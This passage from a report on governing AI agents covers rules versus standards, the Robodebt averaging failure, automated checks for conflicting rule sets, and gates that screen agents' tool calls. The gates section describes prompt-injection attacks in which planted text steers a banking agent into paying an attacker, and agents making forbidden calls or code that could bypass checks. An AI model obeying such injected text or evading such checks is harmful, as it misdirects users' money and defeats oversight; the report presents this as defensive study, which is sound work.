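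The theoretical results are more encouraging for split orders. Ray considers a daily cap on an assistant's total transfers to any one recipient. A gate with a trustworthy clock can enforce this cap exactly by keeping a counter for each recipient and day. It can therefore apply this kind of cap to two orders of EUR 3,000 to the same supplier if all the purchasing agents share one counter. The Dogwood language cannot express such a limit because of the product's design, and a different product could support one.

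Ray's exact results assume that the gate can establish the facts it needs without error. This is usually reasonable for amounts and recipients. But a ban on emailing personal data to unapproved recipients depends on whether a text contains personal data, and only a fallible judge can assess that. Ray proves that the information a judge has about a single decision sets a minimum rate of false blocks for each rate of missed violations. More rules or judges cannot lower this minimum unless they bring new information.

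### Preventing violations or detecting them

Researchers on multi-agent systems, in which several independent programs interact, faced the same choice before language models existed. In *Norms in Multiagent Systems*, Vázquez-Salceda, Aldewereld and Dignum distinguish two ways to make a norm effective: constrain the agents so that they cannot violate it, or detect violations and react to them. Prevention requires full control over the agent. An auction house can reject a bid that breaks its protocol, but it can't stop two bidders from agreeing on a price in private. In *Monitoring norms*, Dastani, Torroni and Yorke-Smith call a system that prevents all violations "regimented", and they consider monitoring fundamental where this is impossible.

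How to monitor depends on how difficult the check is. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues suggest these approaches:

- If software can check the norm quickly at any time, it should do so whenever necessary. Access permissions are an example.
- If the check is slow only because the data is badly organised, developers should add a counter, an alarm or an index. To establish that a buyer has bid at least once, a platform can keep a list of each buyer's bids instead of searching every auction log.
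- If the check takes too much time or computing power, the system can run it every night, or on a random sample, as airports do with passengers.
- If the system lacks the knowledge to decide, a person must. For example, software alone cannot tell whether an entry in a police register is factually wrong.
- If nobody can observe the violation directly, the designers should look for an observable proxy.

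A company could check a random sample of its supplier rankings each month, even though it could not review every ranking before the agent acts.

Someone has to respond when a violation is detected. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues want each norm to come with a plan that includes both sanctions and repairs, meaning steps that return the system to an acceptable state. For a purchasing agent, a repair might be to cancel the order. Sanctions are harder to transfer to AI agents. A fine deters a supplier because it would lose money, but the purchasing agent has no money of its own. The company can withdraw the agent's permissions, but any financial penalty falls on the company or on the people responsible for the agent. The owner in Koch's list of elements therefore has a practical function, since without an owner a detected violation may have no consequences for anyone.

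Detecting violations afterward has an advantage over blocking them when a violation may be justified. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues accept that agents sometimes break norms and that this can benefit the system as a whole. If a factory floods at night and the only pump for sale comes from an unlisted supplier, a strict gate stops the order, whereas with later review the order goes through and reviewers ask for an explanation in the morning. Later review would be a poor choice for payments to a fraudster, because the company may never recover the money.

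### Rules and standards

Lawyers draw a similar distinction between rules and standards, although they use the word "standard" differently from the technical standards bodies. A rule fixes in advance what people must do, such as driving no faster than 50 km/h, while a standard, such as driving with reasonable care, leaves much of its content for a court to settle after the event. Kaplow (1992), in the economic analysis *Rules Versus Standards*, argues that rules usually cost more to write, while standards cost more to apply, both for people who want to know what they may do and for the court that later judges them. People are also more likely to follow a rule if they can cheaply find out what it requires.

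A company writes a rule once but must interpret a standard in every case, so rules should become more attractive the more often the same question arises. An agent that places hundreds of orders a day raises the same questions very often. Using a classifier as the judge weakens this argument because the standard then takes little effort to apply, but the classifier can still be wrong, and the company may find out only after the agent has acted.

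Even a good rule leaves some cases open. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, Hart gives the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers cars and buses, but whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or a child's electric toy car is unclear. Hart calls this uncertainty "open texture". Any rule written in general words has it, and rules about interpretation can't remove it because they use general words too.

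More careful drafting would help only up to a point, because legislators cannot foresee every combination of facts and so have not fully decided what they want. Those who banned cars chose quiet over drivers' convenience, but they never weighed quiet against a child's pleasure in a toy car. Someone has to make that choice when the toy car arrives. Freezing the meaning of "vehicle" in advance would make the outcome predictable, but Hart warns that it settles questions before anyone has understood them. Software freezes meanings in this way unless its designers provide for escalation.

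Hart thought a rule's wording could settle the clear cases. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller disagreed, giving the example of a working military truck that veterans want to set up in the park as a memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle, yet the ban may not have been meant for it. According to Schauer's *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (2008), Fuller used the example to argue that a rule's wording can never determine a legal outcome by itself. If Fuller was right, a gate that escalates only unclear cases will miss cases like the truck, which clearly fit the wording but still need a person's judgment.

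Hart also describes a way to make a vague standard more definite. A legislature may require an industry to charge a "fair rate" and leave an agency to decide, after an inquiry, what that means for the industry. A company could treat fair supplier ranking similarly. Its purchasing committee could hear suppliers' complaints and write specific rules for office furniture, where prices are easy to compare, while continuing to judge consultancy contracts individually.

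### When the proxy departs from the norm: Robodebt

The amount of an order is a proxy for whether it needs a second opinion, much as the user's assent is a proxy in the home-care robot's rules. Like any rule based on a proxy, the EUR 5,000 limit covers some cases it should not and misses others. It holds a routine EUR 5,200 order for printer paper and releases a pointless EUR 4,900 consultancy contract. These errors can become more common as prices rise or as employees learn to split orders. A proxy can also measure the wrong thing from the start.

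Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, used such a proxy to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. It relied on automated data matching and fixed arithmetic, not AI. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), made 57 recommendations.

The law based a person's entitlement on their income in each fortnight, but the tax office had annual figures from employers. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the scheme divided the annual income evenly among the fortnights and compared the average with the income the person had reported for each one. If the average was higher, the system treated the person as having reported too little. People who could not disprove this received a demand for repayment.

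Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight from July to December, loses her job, and receives benefits from January to June. She correctly reports that she earned nothing during those months. The tax office's record shows A$13,000 for the year, and if her employer has given the whole year as the period of employment, averaging produces A$500 for each of the 26 fortnights. The system then treats her as having failed to report A$500 in each of the 13 fortnights she was on benefits. The annual total is right, but her entitlement depended on when she earned the money, and averaging discards that information. The figures are illustrative, but the situation was common. ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* quotes expert witness Peter Whiteford as pointing out that Australia had amended its welfare law more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage part-time and casual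 work.

Averaging gives the correct figure for someone with the same pay every fortnight. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*, officials had used it occasionally before the scheme, usually with the recipient's agreement and other evidence of a regular income. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* describes how the scheme turned this exception into the default. Compliance officers had previously examined files and asked employers for information, but under the scheme recipients had to supply the evidence themselves, for periods going back up to five years. They also faced a possible 10% penalty on top of the debt.

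Before the launch, the department's own 2014 analysis found that just over 95% of the debts calculated by averaging differed from the manually calculated amount, according to the Attorney-General's Department. This figure does not show how large the differences were, but it should have stopped anyone from treating the proxy as equivalent to the law. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme concluded that averaging, as the scheme used it, did not produce accurate results or comply with the Social Security Act 1991.

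The government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income in November 2019, after the Solicitor-General advised that aspects of the process did not comply with the law. It then repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts, according to excerpts published by Self Employed Australia. The inquiry also knew of a number of people who had died by suicide after the scheme raised alleged debts against them.

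The scheme's averaging rule would score well on several of Koch's criteria because it was crisp, needed no judgment, used data that the computer already had, and left clear records. The legal requirement would fail on observability because the tax data did not contain fortnightly income. A company following Koch's steps could easily miss this failure, since it rewrites the objective as a control before scoring it and may then score only the control. The company should also score the original requirement and test the control on cases that people have already decided correctly.

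Robodebt had such a test, but it did not help. Lawyers in the department responsible for welfare policy had also advised in 2014 that debts based on averaging might not be consistent with the law. The Cabinet proposal did not explicitly mention averaging. In 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading colleagues while the Cabinet proposal was being prepared and the other by misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared four other people. A better method for sorting requirements might have exposed the flaw again, but it would not have forced anyone to act on it.

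### When a crude rule is still preferable

Human discretion can also be inconsistent, so these failures do not prove that people should make all such decisions individually. In 2017, during the Ombudsman's investigation of Robodebt, a government lawyer who had worked on the 2014 advice wrote new advice that supported averaging. The inquiry found that the new advice contradicted the earlier advice and was wrong, and that pressure from a colleague had influenced it. No change in the law justified the difference. This single case does not establish how often officials disagree, but it shows that a person may apply a standard differently depending on who is asking.

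A fixed rule that everyone can read is harder to bend for a particular case. A purchasing manager who approves large orders for friends and questions everyone else's may do more harm than a spending limit set slightly too low. A fixed rule also tells people in advance what to expect. Hart observes that under a vague standard, people may learn what was required only when a court finds that they violated it.

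Hart's account suggests that a simple rule works well when one feature of the situation matters so much that other circumstances rarely change the verdict. A ban on killing works because it has few exceptions, such as self-defence, and legislators can state them fairly simply. In other cases, such as which side of the road people drive on, having a clear rule matters more than which rule is chosen. A company's choice of EUR 5,000 instead of EUR 4,500 is partly of this kind.

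Whether a crude rule is acceptable also depends on what happens when it is wrong. If the spending limit stops a harmless order, a manager spends a few minutes on it and the order goes out later. A crude rule is acceptable there, especially if it prevents a payment that nobody could reverse. When averaging flagged an innocent person, that person had to find old payslips or repay money they did not owe, while the department that had chosen the rule avoided the work of checking. Because the system was fast and consistent, it put more people in that position.

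People affected by a crude rule therefore need a realistic way to challenge it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that government departments using automated decisions give people a clear way to seek review, explain the process in plain language, and make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. It also proposed a body to audit such systems. A published rule and a manager who can override it may be enough for an internal spending limit, but a system that can be used to demand money from thousands of people needs reviewers who are independent of the department collecting the money.

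## Checking a rule set before it runs

Developers can find some faults in the rules themselves before the software runs, whereas appeals and audits deal with a rule after it has harmed someone. For example, two rules may require opposite things, or a rule may block an action that the system needs to take. These faults are easy to miss when reading the list from top to bottom, because each rule can look sensible by itself.

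### Four faults

In *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024) define four such faults for SLEEC rules, the "when, then, unless" rules that specialists and users write together for systems such as the home-care robot. The definitions use L(R), the set of all courses of events that obey every rule in R. A course of events records what happens, when it happens and what the system can observe at each moment.

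| Fault | What is wrong | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | a rule takes effect in a situation where no system could obey all the rules | a history has broken no rule so far, but none of its continuations is in L(R) |
| Redundancy | a rule r adds nothing | L(R without r) = L(R) |
| Insufficiency | the rules permit a harmful behaviour c | some course of events in L(R) includes c |
| Over-restrictiveness | the rules exclude a behaviour p that the system needs | no course of events in L(R) includes p |

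Some rules always conflict. If one rule requires a robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request and another forbids it to open them for 40 minutes after a request, the robot will break one of them every time someone makes a request. People who write rules tend to notice conflicts like this, but conflicts that arise only when events happen at certain times are much harder to see.

A rule is redundant if it adds nothing to the others. Suppose the robot must signal as soon as a dressed user asks for the curtains, and must open them within 20 minutes of the signal. A third rule that it must open them within 30 minutes of the request is redundant, but would matter if someone changed the 20 minutes to 40. Redundant rules do no harm while they agree. But if a company states its EUR 5,000 spending limit in two places and later raises only one of them, the old limit stays in force.

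The spending limit is also insufficient if the company wants to prevent large unapproved purchases from one supplier, because it permits two orders of EUR 3,000. Time limits can combine to make a rule set over-restrictive. A robot that must call support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave the user within 15 minutes of the call must leave within 25 minutes of the fall, so it cannot stay for half an hour even if its designers want it to.

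### A fall followed by a fire

Two of the home-care robot's rules conflict only at certain times. R2 requires an emergency call within 2 minutes of a smoke alarm. R3 requires a call within 4 minutes of a fall, but forbids any call for 4 minutes if the user refuses.

Suppose the user falls at minute 0 and refuses help. R3 then forbids calls from minute 0 through minute 4. If the smoke alarm goes off at minute a, R2 requires a call between a and a + 2. The ban covers that whole period when a ≥ 0 and a + 2 ≤ 4, so the robot cannot obey both rules if the alarm goes off from minute 0 through minute 2.

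| Alarm at minute | R2 requires a call in minutes | Time left with a 4-minute ban | Time left with a 1-minute ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 2 | none | after 1, up to 2 |
| 1 | 1 to 3 | none | after 1, up to 3 |
| 2 | 2 to 4 | none | 2 to 4 |
| 3 | 3 to 5 | after 4, up to 5 | 3 to 5 |
| 4 | 4 to 6 | after 4, up to 6 | 4 to 6 |

If an alarm comes in the first two minutes after the fall, the robot therefore has no permitted option. If it comes later, the robot can wait for the ban to end and still meet its deadline. Calinescu and colleagues give the ban as 4 minutes in their table of rules but as 3 in their explanation. With a 3-minute ban, the conflict would arise only for alarms in the first minute.

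Their solution is to shorten the ban to 1 minute. R2 always allows 2 minutes, so the robot still has time to call after the ban if the alarm sounds at the same time as the fall or later. The rules can still conflict if the alarm sounds first. If it sounds 90 seconds before the fall and the robot has not called yet, the deadline passes 30 seconds after the fall, during the ban. The robot would avoid this by calling as soon as it detects smoke, but R2 does not require that.

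Under the shorter ban, the robot may also have to wait for up to a minute during a fire because the user refused help with a fall, and no consistency check would detect this problem. It seems better to let a smoke alarm override the refusal, whatever the timing, and Calinescu and colleagues give the alarm this priority when they describe how the finished robot should behave.

R3 is over-restrictive because it leaves an unconscious user without help. The revised rule applies the ban only if the user is responsive and refuses. The robot therefore needs a new ability to ask "Are you okay?" and detect whether the user responds.

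### Checking pairs and checking the whole set

Calinescu and colleagues describe two tools that find such faults automatically. The first, SLEEC-TK, translates the rules into a process algebra, a notation for systems that react to events. An event called "tock" marks the passing of each unit of time. A model checker, a program that explores the states a model can reach, then examines the rules in pairs. It reports any pair that no robot could always obey together, and any pair in which one rule makes the other unnecessary. This is enough to find the conflict between R2 and R3, but it would miss the redundant curtain rule, which follows only from two other rules combined.

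SLEEC-TK can also compare the rules with a model of the robot's design. In one example, this revealed a fault in the design rather than in the rules. The engineers had let the robot finish its current task before it switched to emergency procedures. The tool produced a sequence of events in which the user falls while the robot is fetching ingredients, and the robot takes five minutes to call for help, although R3 allows only four.

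The second tool, LEGOS-SLEEC, translates the whole rule set into logic and gives it to a satisfiability checker. Such a program either finds a case in which all the statements it receives are true or proves that no such case exists. Most of the faults translate directly into questions of this kind:

- To test whether a rule is redundant, the tool combines the other rules with the statement that the robot breaks this one. If no case fits, the rule is redundant.
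- To test for insufficiency, it adds a harmful behaviour that someone has described. If a case fits, it is a concrete example of the harm, with times.
- To test for over-restrictiveness, it adds something the system must be able to do. If no case fits, the rules prevent it, and the proof identifies the clauses responsible.

To find conflicts that depend on timing, LEGOS-SLEEC searches for bans that cover the entire period in which an event must happen, much like the calculation for the fall and the fire. Feng and colleagues prove that the conflicts it finds this way are real. But the method does not cover some less direct conflicts, so a rule set may still have conflicts when the tool reports none.

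Feng and colleagues tried the tool on nine systems, including care robots, a hospital triage system and a forest-protection agent. Eight people, among them an ethicist, a lawyer, a psychologist and three engineers, had written 233 rules for these systems and met to review and agree on them. The tool still found 20 conflicts, 8 redundancies, 2 cases of over-restrictiveness and 38 insufficiencies that the rule writers accepted as real. It took less than a minute per system. All 20 conflicts arose only in particular circumstances, which explains why a careful manual review had missed them. The rule writers were also co-authors of the paper but had no part in developing the tool.

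They rejected another six reported insufficiencies as false alarms. Deciding which reports were real took long discussions, for example about whether it is bad for patients to be able to disconnect the sensors that track their health, a question that logic cannot settle. The tool also tests only for harms that someone has written down.

### Faults in machine-extracted rules

Rules that a language model extracts from a policy can have cruder faults than the SLEEC rules, which came from people. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) counted these faults in *NOMOS*, a paper about a compiler of the same name that turns a written policy into rules for a gate. All three authors work for the company that developed the compiler. The company has not released the software, but the paper prints every rule the gate enforced.

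Their main test material was τ²-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents that Barres, Dong and colleagues introduced in *τ²-Bench* (2025). In each task, an agent talks to a customer simulated by a second language model and uses tools to read and change records in a mock database. The agent also has a written policy to follow. Scoring varies by domain but largely checks whether the records end up in the right state. The benchmark has 50 tasks for an airline, 115 for an online shop and 114 for a telecom company. In the telecom tasks, customers also have tools and can, for example, switch off airplane mode on their phones. The airline's booking software does not check whether a cancellation meets the policy's conditions, so without a gate, only the agent can stop a cancellation that breaks the policy.

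NOMOS processes a policy in four passes:

1. Software splits the policy into clauses.
2. A language model proposes rules for each clause. It has to choose the condition from a fixed list that a person has prepared, such as "the cabin is basic economy". It goes through the policy five times.
3. Ordinary software compares each proposed rule with the list of available tools and their inputs, and repairs or rejects faulty ones. It also drops rules that most of the five runs did not produce.
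4. Software saves each remaining rule together with the policy sentence it came from.

One clause in the shop's policy shows why the third pass is necessary. It requires the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation by finding their user ID, either from an email address or from a name and zip code. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication was complete. The blocked tools included the two that look up user IDs, so no agent could have authenticated a customer. The compiler repaired the rule by removing those two tools from the blocked list.

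Yu and colleagues found five kinds of structural fault:

| Structural fault | Airline | Shop |
|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks the tool that would satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| The rule demands the customer's confirmation for merely looking something up | 5 | 0 |
| The condition needs an input that the tool does not have | 8 | 1 |
| No tool in the system can ever satisfy the condition | 5 | 0 |
| The rule covers all tools without a good reason | 11 | 2 |
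| Total faulty candidates | 29 of 79 (36.7%) | 7 of 53 (13.2%) |

Only 10 of the 79 airline candidates and 5 of the 53 shop candidates survived as separate rules. Most of the others were duplicates, because the model had processed each clause five times. The compiler rejected only 27 airline candidates and 3 shop candidates.

Most of these faults would make a rule set too restrictive, but a missing input can also make it too permissive. In a second series of tests, conditions counted as false when their input was missing. The faulty rules then never blocked anything, so they would have given the company no protection.

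To measure how much the checks matter, Yu and colleagues turned them off for a separate set of candidates. Of the rules the compiler produced without them, 8 of the 14 for the airline and 3 of the 5 for the shop could not function. With all the checks on, every rule could function. A more powerful commercial model made some of the same mistakes. One of its rules required authentication for all 14 of the airline's tools, but the airline has no tool for authenticating anyone, so the agent could not have done anything.

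The third pass checks each rule separately for deadlocks, so it can miss a deadlock between two rules when one blocks a tool that the other depends on. Yu and colleagues constructed such a pair, and the gate loaded it without a warning. LEGOS-SLEEC checks the whole rule set together, which is meant to catch such interactions, but someone would first have to translate the gate's rules and tools into its logic.

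### Replaying recorded conversations

A rule can also run without error and forbid the wrong thing. The telecom policy requires the agent to check that a bill is overdue before it sends the customer a payment request. During development, the compiler turned this into a rule that blocked payment requests when a bill was overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one. The structural checks found no fault because the tool existed and the inputs matched.

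Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying recorded conversations in which an agent without a gate had completed its task. They computed whether the new rules would have refused each tool call in the recordings. The faulty rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests, or 95.9%. NOMOS flags a rule for repair when it refuses at least 90% of the calls to one tool. The rule also applied to the tool that reactivates a suspended phone line, where it would have refused none of 44 calls. The right repair was therefore to detach the rule from payment requests and keep it for phone lines.

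This is an easy way to test a rule on cases that turned out well. But the benchmark scored only the result of each conversation, and an agent can reach the right result after skipping a required confirmation. Some refusals in the replay may therefore be correct. The replay also cannot show what the agent would have done after a refusal. It might have asked for the confirmation and tried again.

Rules for rare actions are also hard to check. The airline's confirmation rule refused 5 of 6 bookings (83.3%) but would have had to refuse all six to reach the threshold. The replay flagged none of the final airline and shop rules, but the recordings contained no successful conversation in which the agent issued a compensation certificate, so they provide no evidence about the rule for that action.

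The customers in these recordings were simulated too. Barres and colleagues report an error rate of 40% for the simulated shop customers in an earlier version of the benchmark, with critical errors in 12%. A company with records of real conversations could run a more convincing test.

### Working rules that misread the policy

The airline policy states that "Basic economy flights cannot be modified." NOMOS turned this into a rule that blocks the flight-update tool for basic economy bookings. The rule passed the structural checks, and the replay did not flag it. But a few lines later, the policy allows all customers, including those in basic economy, to change cabin if they keep the same flights. The agent uses the same tool for both kinds of change, so the rule also blocks permitted cabin changes.

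A comparison with hand-written rules did not reveal the mistake, because those rules contained the same misreading. Yu and colleagues had a separate set of 16 hand-written airline rules, which would have refused all 228 calls that the compiled rules refused in the recordings. This agreement made the compiled rules' precision appear perfect.

Yu and colleagues found the error when they gave an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the full policy and 109 refused calls from successful conversations. The model classified 57 of the calls as permissible. Nine of these disagreements were about facts or specific clauses. The gate had correctly refused six of those nine calls and wrongly refused the other three, which were cabin upgrades.

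The remaining 48 disputes were about the meaning of one sentence in the policy, which requires the customer's explicit confirmation "before taking any actions" that change the records. If a customer agrees to a list of three changes, the model applies that single yes to all three, while the gate requires a new one for each. The wording arguably favours the gate, but most customers would probably find three confirmations excessive. The airline has to decide which interpretation to enforce.

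Clauses that never became rules are also easy to overlook. The compiler proposed rules from only 6 of the 8 sections in the airline policy and 8 of the 12 in the shop policy. For example, no rule covers the shop's requirement that refunds go to the original payment method or a gift card.

### Who should review the rules

A reviewer who compared the basic-economy rule only with its source sentence would have approved it, so reviewers need to read the whole section of the policy and know what each tool does. The person responsible for the policy knows about the cabin exception, and an engineer knows that one tool changes both flights and cabins, so the two should review the rules together. Someone who serves customers every day should join them, because that person is likely to remember that basic-economy passengers ask for upgrades.

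The reviewers should start with the policy and a set of real cases before they look at any finished rules. Otherwise they may accept an interpretation just because the rules already use it. For each policy section that produced no rules, they should record why it needs none or who will enforce it instead.

An AI model can provide a useful second opinion, as it did for the cabin upgrades, but its judgment should not be final. In another comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the hand-written rules disagreed about 77 of 159 tool calls. According to the records, the model had the facts wrong in 30 of these cases. For instance, it treated bookings made 23 hours earlier as past a 24-hour cancellation deadline. It also found three violations that the hand-written rules had missed. Newer models probably make fewer factual errors, but most of the other disagreements were about what the policy means, which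 the airline or the shop has to decide.

When rules conflict, someone with the authority to choose between the aims behind them has to resolve the conflict. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a health-monitoring system that is tracking a patient outdoors when the patient's consent changes. The new consent no longer covers the tracking, but the system's monitoring goal requires it to continue, so the software cannot satisfy both. LEGOS-SLEEC identified the two conflicting rules, and the developers could trace them to the values that the participants had discussed earlier. An engineer could easily give either rule priority, but patients and clinicians should decide which one gets it.

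People without technical training can do this work only if they understand the tool's reports. An earlier version of LEGOS-SLEEC listed every sensor value at every moment, and in one case the reviewers used only 1 of the 21 values they received. Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025), in *LEGOS-SLEEC*, removed the irrelevant values and tested the new reports with a philosopher, a psychologist, a doctor and a software engineer. All four resolved problems faster with the new reports, but four people are too few to estimate how much others would benefit.

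Each correction can introduce a new fault, so the company should repeat the automatic checks after the reviewers finish. NOMOS repeats most of its structural checks whenever someone loads a rule file, including one edited by hand. It does not repeat the check for missing inputs, so an engineer has to run that one separately.

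## Gates that allow or block an agent's actions

Once reviewers have approved a rule set, a gate can apply it to every tool call that an agent proposes. AgentDojo, a public benchmark of attacks on AI agents, includes a task in which a customer asks a banking agent to pay the bill in a file. An attacker has added a message to the file, written as if from the customer, with instructions to pay the attacker's account. This attack is called prompt injection because the agent may follow instructions that were inserted into the text it reads. Yu and colleagues ran this task with rules from NOMOS, their policy compiler. The agent followed the attacker's instructions, but the gate blocked the payment.

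### One tool call, step by step

1. The agent proposes a call to `send_money`, with an amount of 50 and the attacker's account as the recipient. The gate intercepts the call before the banking software receives it.
2. The gate gathers the facts that its rules need. Here these are the accounts that the customer has named and the accounts in the transaction history.
3. It evaluates the rules. One of them allows payments only to those accounts, and the attacker's account is not among them.
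4. It blocks the call and returns an error to the agent that names the rule, so the agent can try something else.
5. It records the call, the rule and the decision. Kaptein and colleagues would also record the path so far and the version of the policy in force, so that an auditor can reproduce the decision later.

The gate did not have to detect that the message was an attack, because it would have blocked a payment to that account whatever the file contained. But the rule also blocks the payment the customer wanted, because the real bill's account number, like the attacker's, appears only in the file.

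### Why the gate sits outside the model

A written instruction leaves the model to decide whether to comply. Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentPolicyForge* that Claude Sonnet 5 made forbidden calls in 13% to 15% of the episodes designed to provoke them, even though its prompt contained the policy. A check inside the agent's own program is not much safer if the agent can write code, because that code could bypass the check. Kaptein and colleagues therefore distinguish voluntary compliance, where the agent consults the gate but could skip it, from enforced compliance, where the agent can reach the tools only through the gate.

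Even an external gate is useless if it accepts every claim the model makes. For example, if a rule requires the customer's consent, the agent may report consent that was claimed only in an attacker's message. The NOMOS gate therefore accepts facts only from the user's own messages and from fields in tool results, such as the list of past payments. Yu and colleagues tested this with attack messages that also claimed the customer had approved the change and the payee was known. The agent tried to carry out the attack in 61 of 144 runs, and the gate blocked the attacker's call every time.

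*LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), another gate, takes its facts from a snapshot of the company's database. It also ties each confirmation to the exact action the customer agreed to, and the agent can use each confirmation only once. NOMOS has the same single-use rule. In one run, a customer confirmed a flight booking, the first attempt failed because of badly formatted data, and the gate blocked the agent when it tried again without telling the customer. The block may annoy the customer, but the second attempt might have differed from the booking they had approved. A repeated call can also book the flight twice if the first call succeeded but the reply was lost. LeanGuard prevents this by recording each approved call before the tool runs.

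A gate must also handle missing facts. If it cannot determine whether a condition is true, a rule that forbids a call when the condition is true will let the call through, while a rule that requires the condition to be true will block it. NOMOS therefore prefers the second form for confirmations. LeanGuard refuses any call for which it cannot evaluate a relevant condition. If the whole gate fails, Kaptein and colleagues consider blocking all agents the only acceptable default where regulation requires the gate's guarantees, so one failure can halt the entire fleet.

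Tool results can mislead a gate too. An attacker who sends the customer a small payment may appear in the transaction history and so count as a known payee. AgentDojo's attacks cannot test this, but they reveal a related weakness. In 8 of 288 attacked runs, the agent responded to the attacker's message by paying someone already in the history, and the gate allowed it. With a second agent model, in one such run the agent sent $40,000 in four instalments, although the customer had only asked a question. The rule checks whether the payee is familiar, which is a poor proxy for whether the customer wants to pay.

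### Scoring a proposed action

Kaptein and colleagues describe such checks in a general form. Each policy j is a function of four inputs that returns a score from 0 to 1:

π_j(A, P, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

A is the agent, P is its path so far, s\* is the action it proposes, and Σ is information shared across all the company's agents, such as which of them have read data from one side of a bank's information barrier. The score is meant to be the probability that the action would violate the policy. The function must be deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same score, because otherwise nobody could check a past decision. The gate then combines the scores of all n policies:

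v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − πₙ)

Suppose an agent has read data with a sensitivity of 3 on a scale up to 5 and is about to email a report to someone outside the company. Two policies apply. The first returns 1 for any external action if the path contains no human approval, and 0 if it does. When the agent sends something outside, the second returns the highest sensitivity the agent has read divided by the maximum, which is 3/5 = 0.6.

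| | Approval policy | Data policy | Combined score v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before approval | 1 | 0.6 | 1 − (0 × 0.4) = 1 |
| After approval | 0 | 0.6 | 1 − (1 × 0.4) = 0.6 |

The company decides what the gate does at each score. The gate can let the action pass, block it and end the task, or pause to ask a person or give the agent a hint. If the company sets the threshold for asking a person at 0.5, the gate will ask again after the manager has approved the email, because approval does not change the data policy's score. Someone has to notice this and either raise the threshold or make the data policy take approvals into account.

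The formula gives the probability of at least one violation only if the policies are statistically independent, an assumption that Kaptein and colleagues leave unstated. This assumption is often false, because several policies may depend on the same fact. If another department adds a second data policy that also returns 0.6 for this email, v rises to 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. But if any email that breaks one policy also breaks the other, the true probability is still 0.6. Ten policies that each return 0.1 produce a combined score of about 0.65, and Kaptein and colleagues warn that many low scores can together block an action that no single policy would. They recommend first running a new policy without enforcing it and logging what it would have done.

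The individual scores may not be probabilities either. A sensitivity of 3 out of 5 does not mean that 60% of such emails break the policy. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that Kyvvu, Kaptein's company, treats scores as indications of severity in its implementation, because nobody has enough labelled data to calibrate them. Most company policies return only 0 or 1. For these, v is 1 if the action violates any policy and 0 otherwise, and independence does not matter.

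Ordinary access control is a special case of a policy function. It returns 0 if the type of action is on the agent's list of permissions and 1 if it is not, and ignores the path, the contents of the action and the shared information. Policies that depend only on the agent, such as a requirement that it has a named owner, can run once before the task starts. A prompt changes which actions the agent is likely to propose but does not evaluate them, so it is not a policy function in this framework.

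### The risk budget

A company could reduce its violations to zero by blocking everything. Kaptein and colleagues therefore want it to maximise the expected value of its agents' completed tasks while keeping expected violations within a limit B, the risk budget:

maximise E[Σ u] subject to E[Σ v_T] ≤ B

Here u is the value of a task, v_T is the score at its last step, E is the expected value, and both sums run over the tasks of all active agents. Σ means a sum here, not the shared information. With B = 0.1, a hundred tasks that each end with a score of 0.001 use up the budget, and the approved email's score of 0.6 would be six times the budget.

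Using only the last step's score can miss a risky action. If the agent sends the email and then saves a note in its own files, the data policy returns 0 for the note, so the task ends with a score of 0 and the risky email never counts against the budget. Taking the highest score along the path would avoid this. The framework also doesn't specify which tasks to stop when the budget runs out. Without calibrated scores, B is hard to interpret as a number of violations, though a company could still use it to compare one month with the next.

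### Duties, waivers and precedence

Many policy languages, such as Cedar, can only permit or forbid each request, and much of what companies require does not fit that form. For example, a company may require an agent that exports customer data to notify the head of information security within an hour. Software has to create this duty when the export happens, check whether the notification has been sent, and respond if the hour passes without one.

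*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) handles some duties by checking the agent's plan before it acts. In one of its benchmarks, an agent that writes a file must later read it back to confirm the result. Soteria makes the agent write its plan in a formal language, and a verifier confirms that every successful route through the plan includes this check. The software checks again for unfulfilled duties when the agent finishes. This suits duties that the agent can fulfil within the task, but another system or a person has to keep track of any that fall due after the task ends.

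A company may also want to waive a duty in particular circumstances, such as when the export is part of a test that the head of information security ordered. A permission cannot do this, because an agent with permission to export the data may still have a duty to report the export.

Finally, policies can contradict each other, so there has to be a way to determine which one takes precedence. In Cedar, a prohibition always overrides a permission. That is a sensible default, but a hospital may want its emergency rules to override its ban on opening records without consent. In Cedar, the hospital has to write this exception into each ban it affects. With a language based on deontic logic, the logic of duties and permissions, it can state once that emergency rules come first. Such languages can also express duties and waivers, and they support reasoning about categories, so that a rule about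 health records applies to X-rays without mentioning them.

### Policy Cards

Mavračić's Policy Cards cover some of this in a simpler form. Each card is a JSON file (a common text format for structured data) for one AI system in one setting. It contains rules that allow, deny or escalate actions, and a separate section for obligations, such as recording a customer's consent. Other sections cover the system's scope, the laws and policies it must follow, monitoring, and the procedure for changing the card. A validator rejects cards with missing sections or unknown fields before the system goes live.

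Mavračić's example for a bank's payment agent includes three rules, simplified here:

| Effect | Condition |
|---|---|
| Allow | identity check passed, low risk score, trusted device, no sanctions match, known payee, and amount up to 2,000 |
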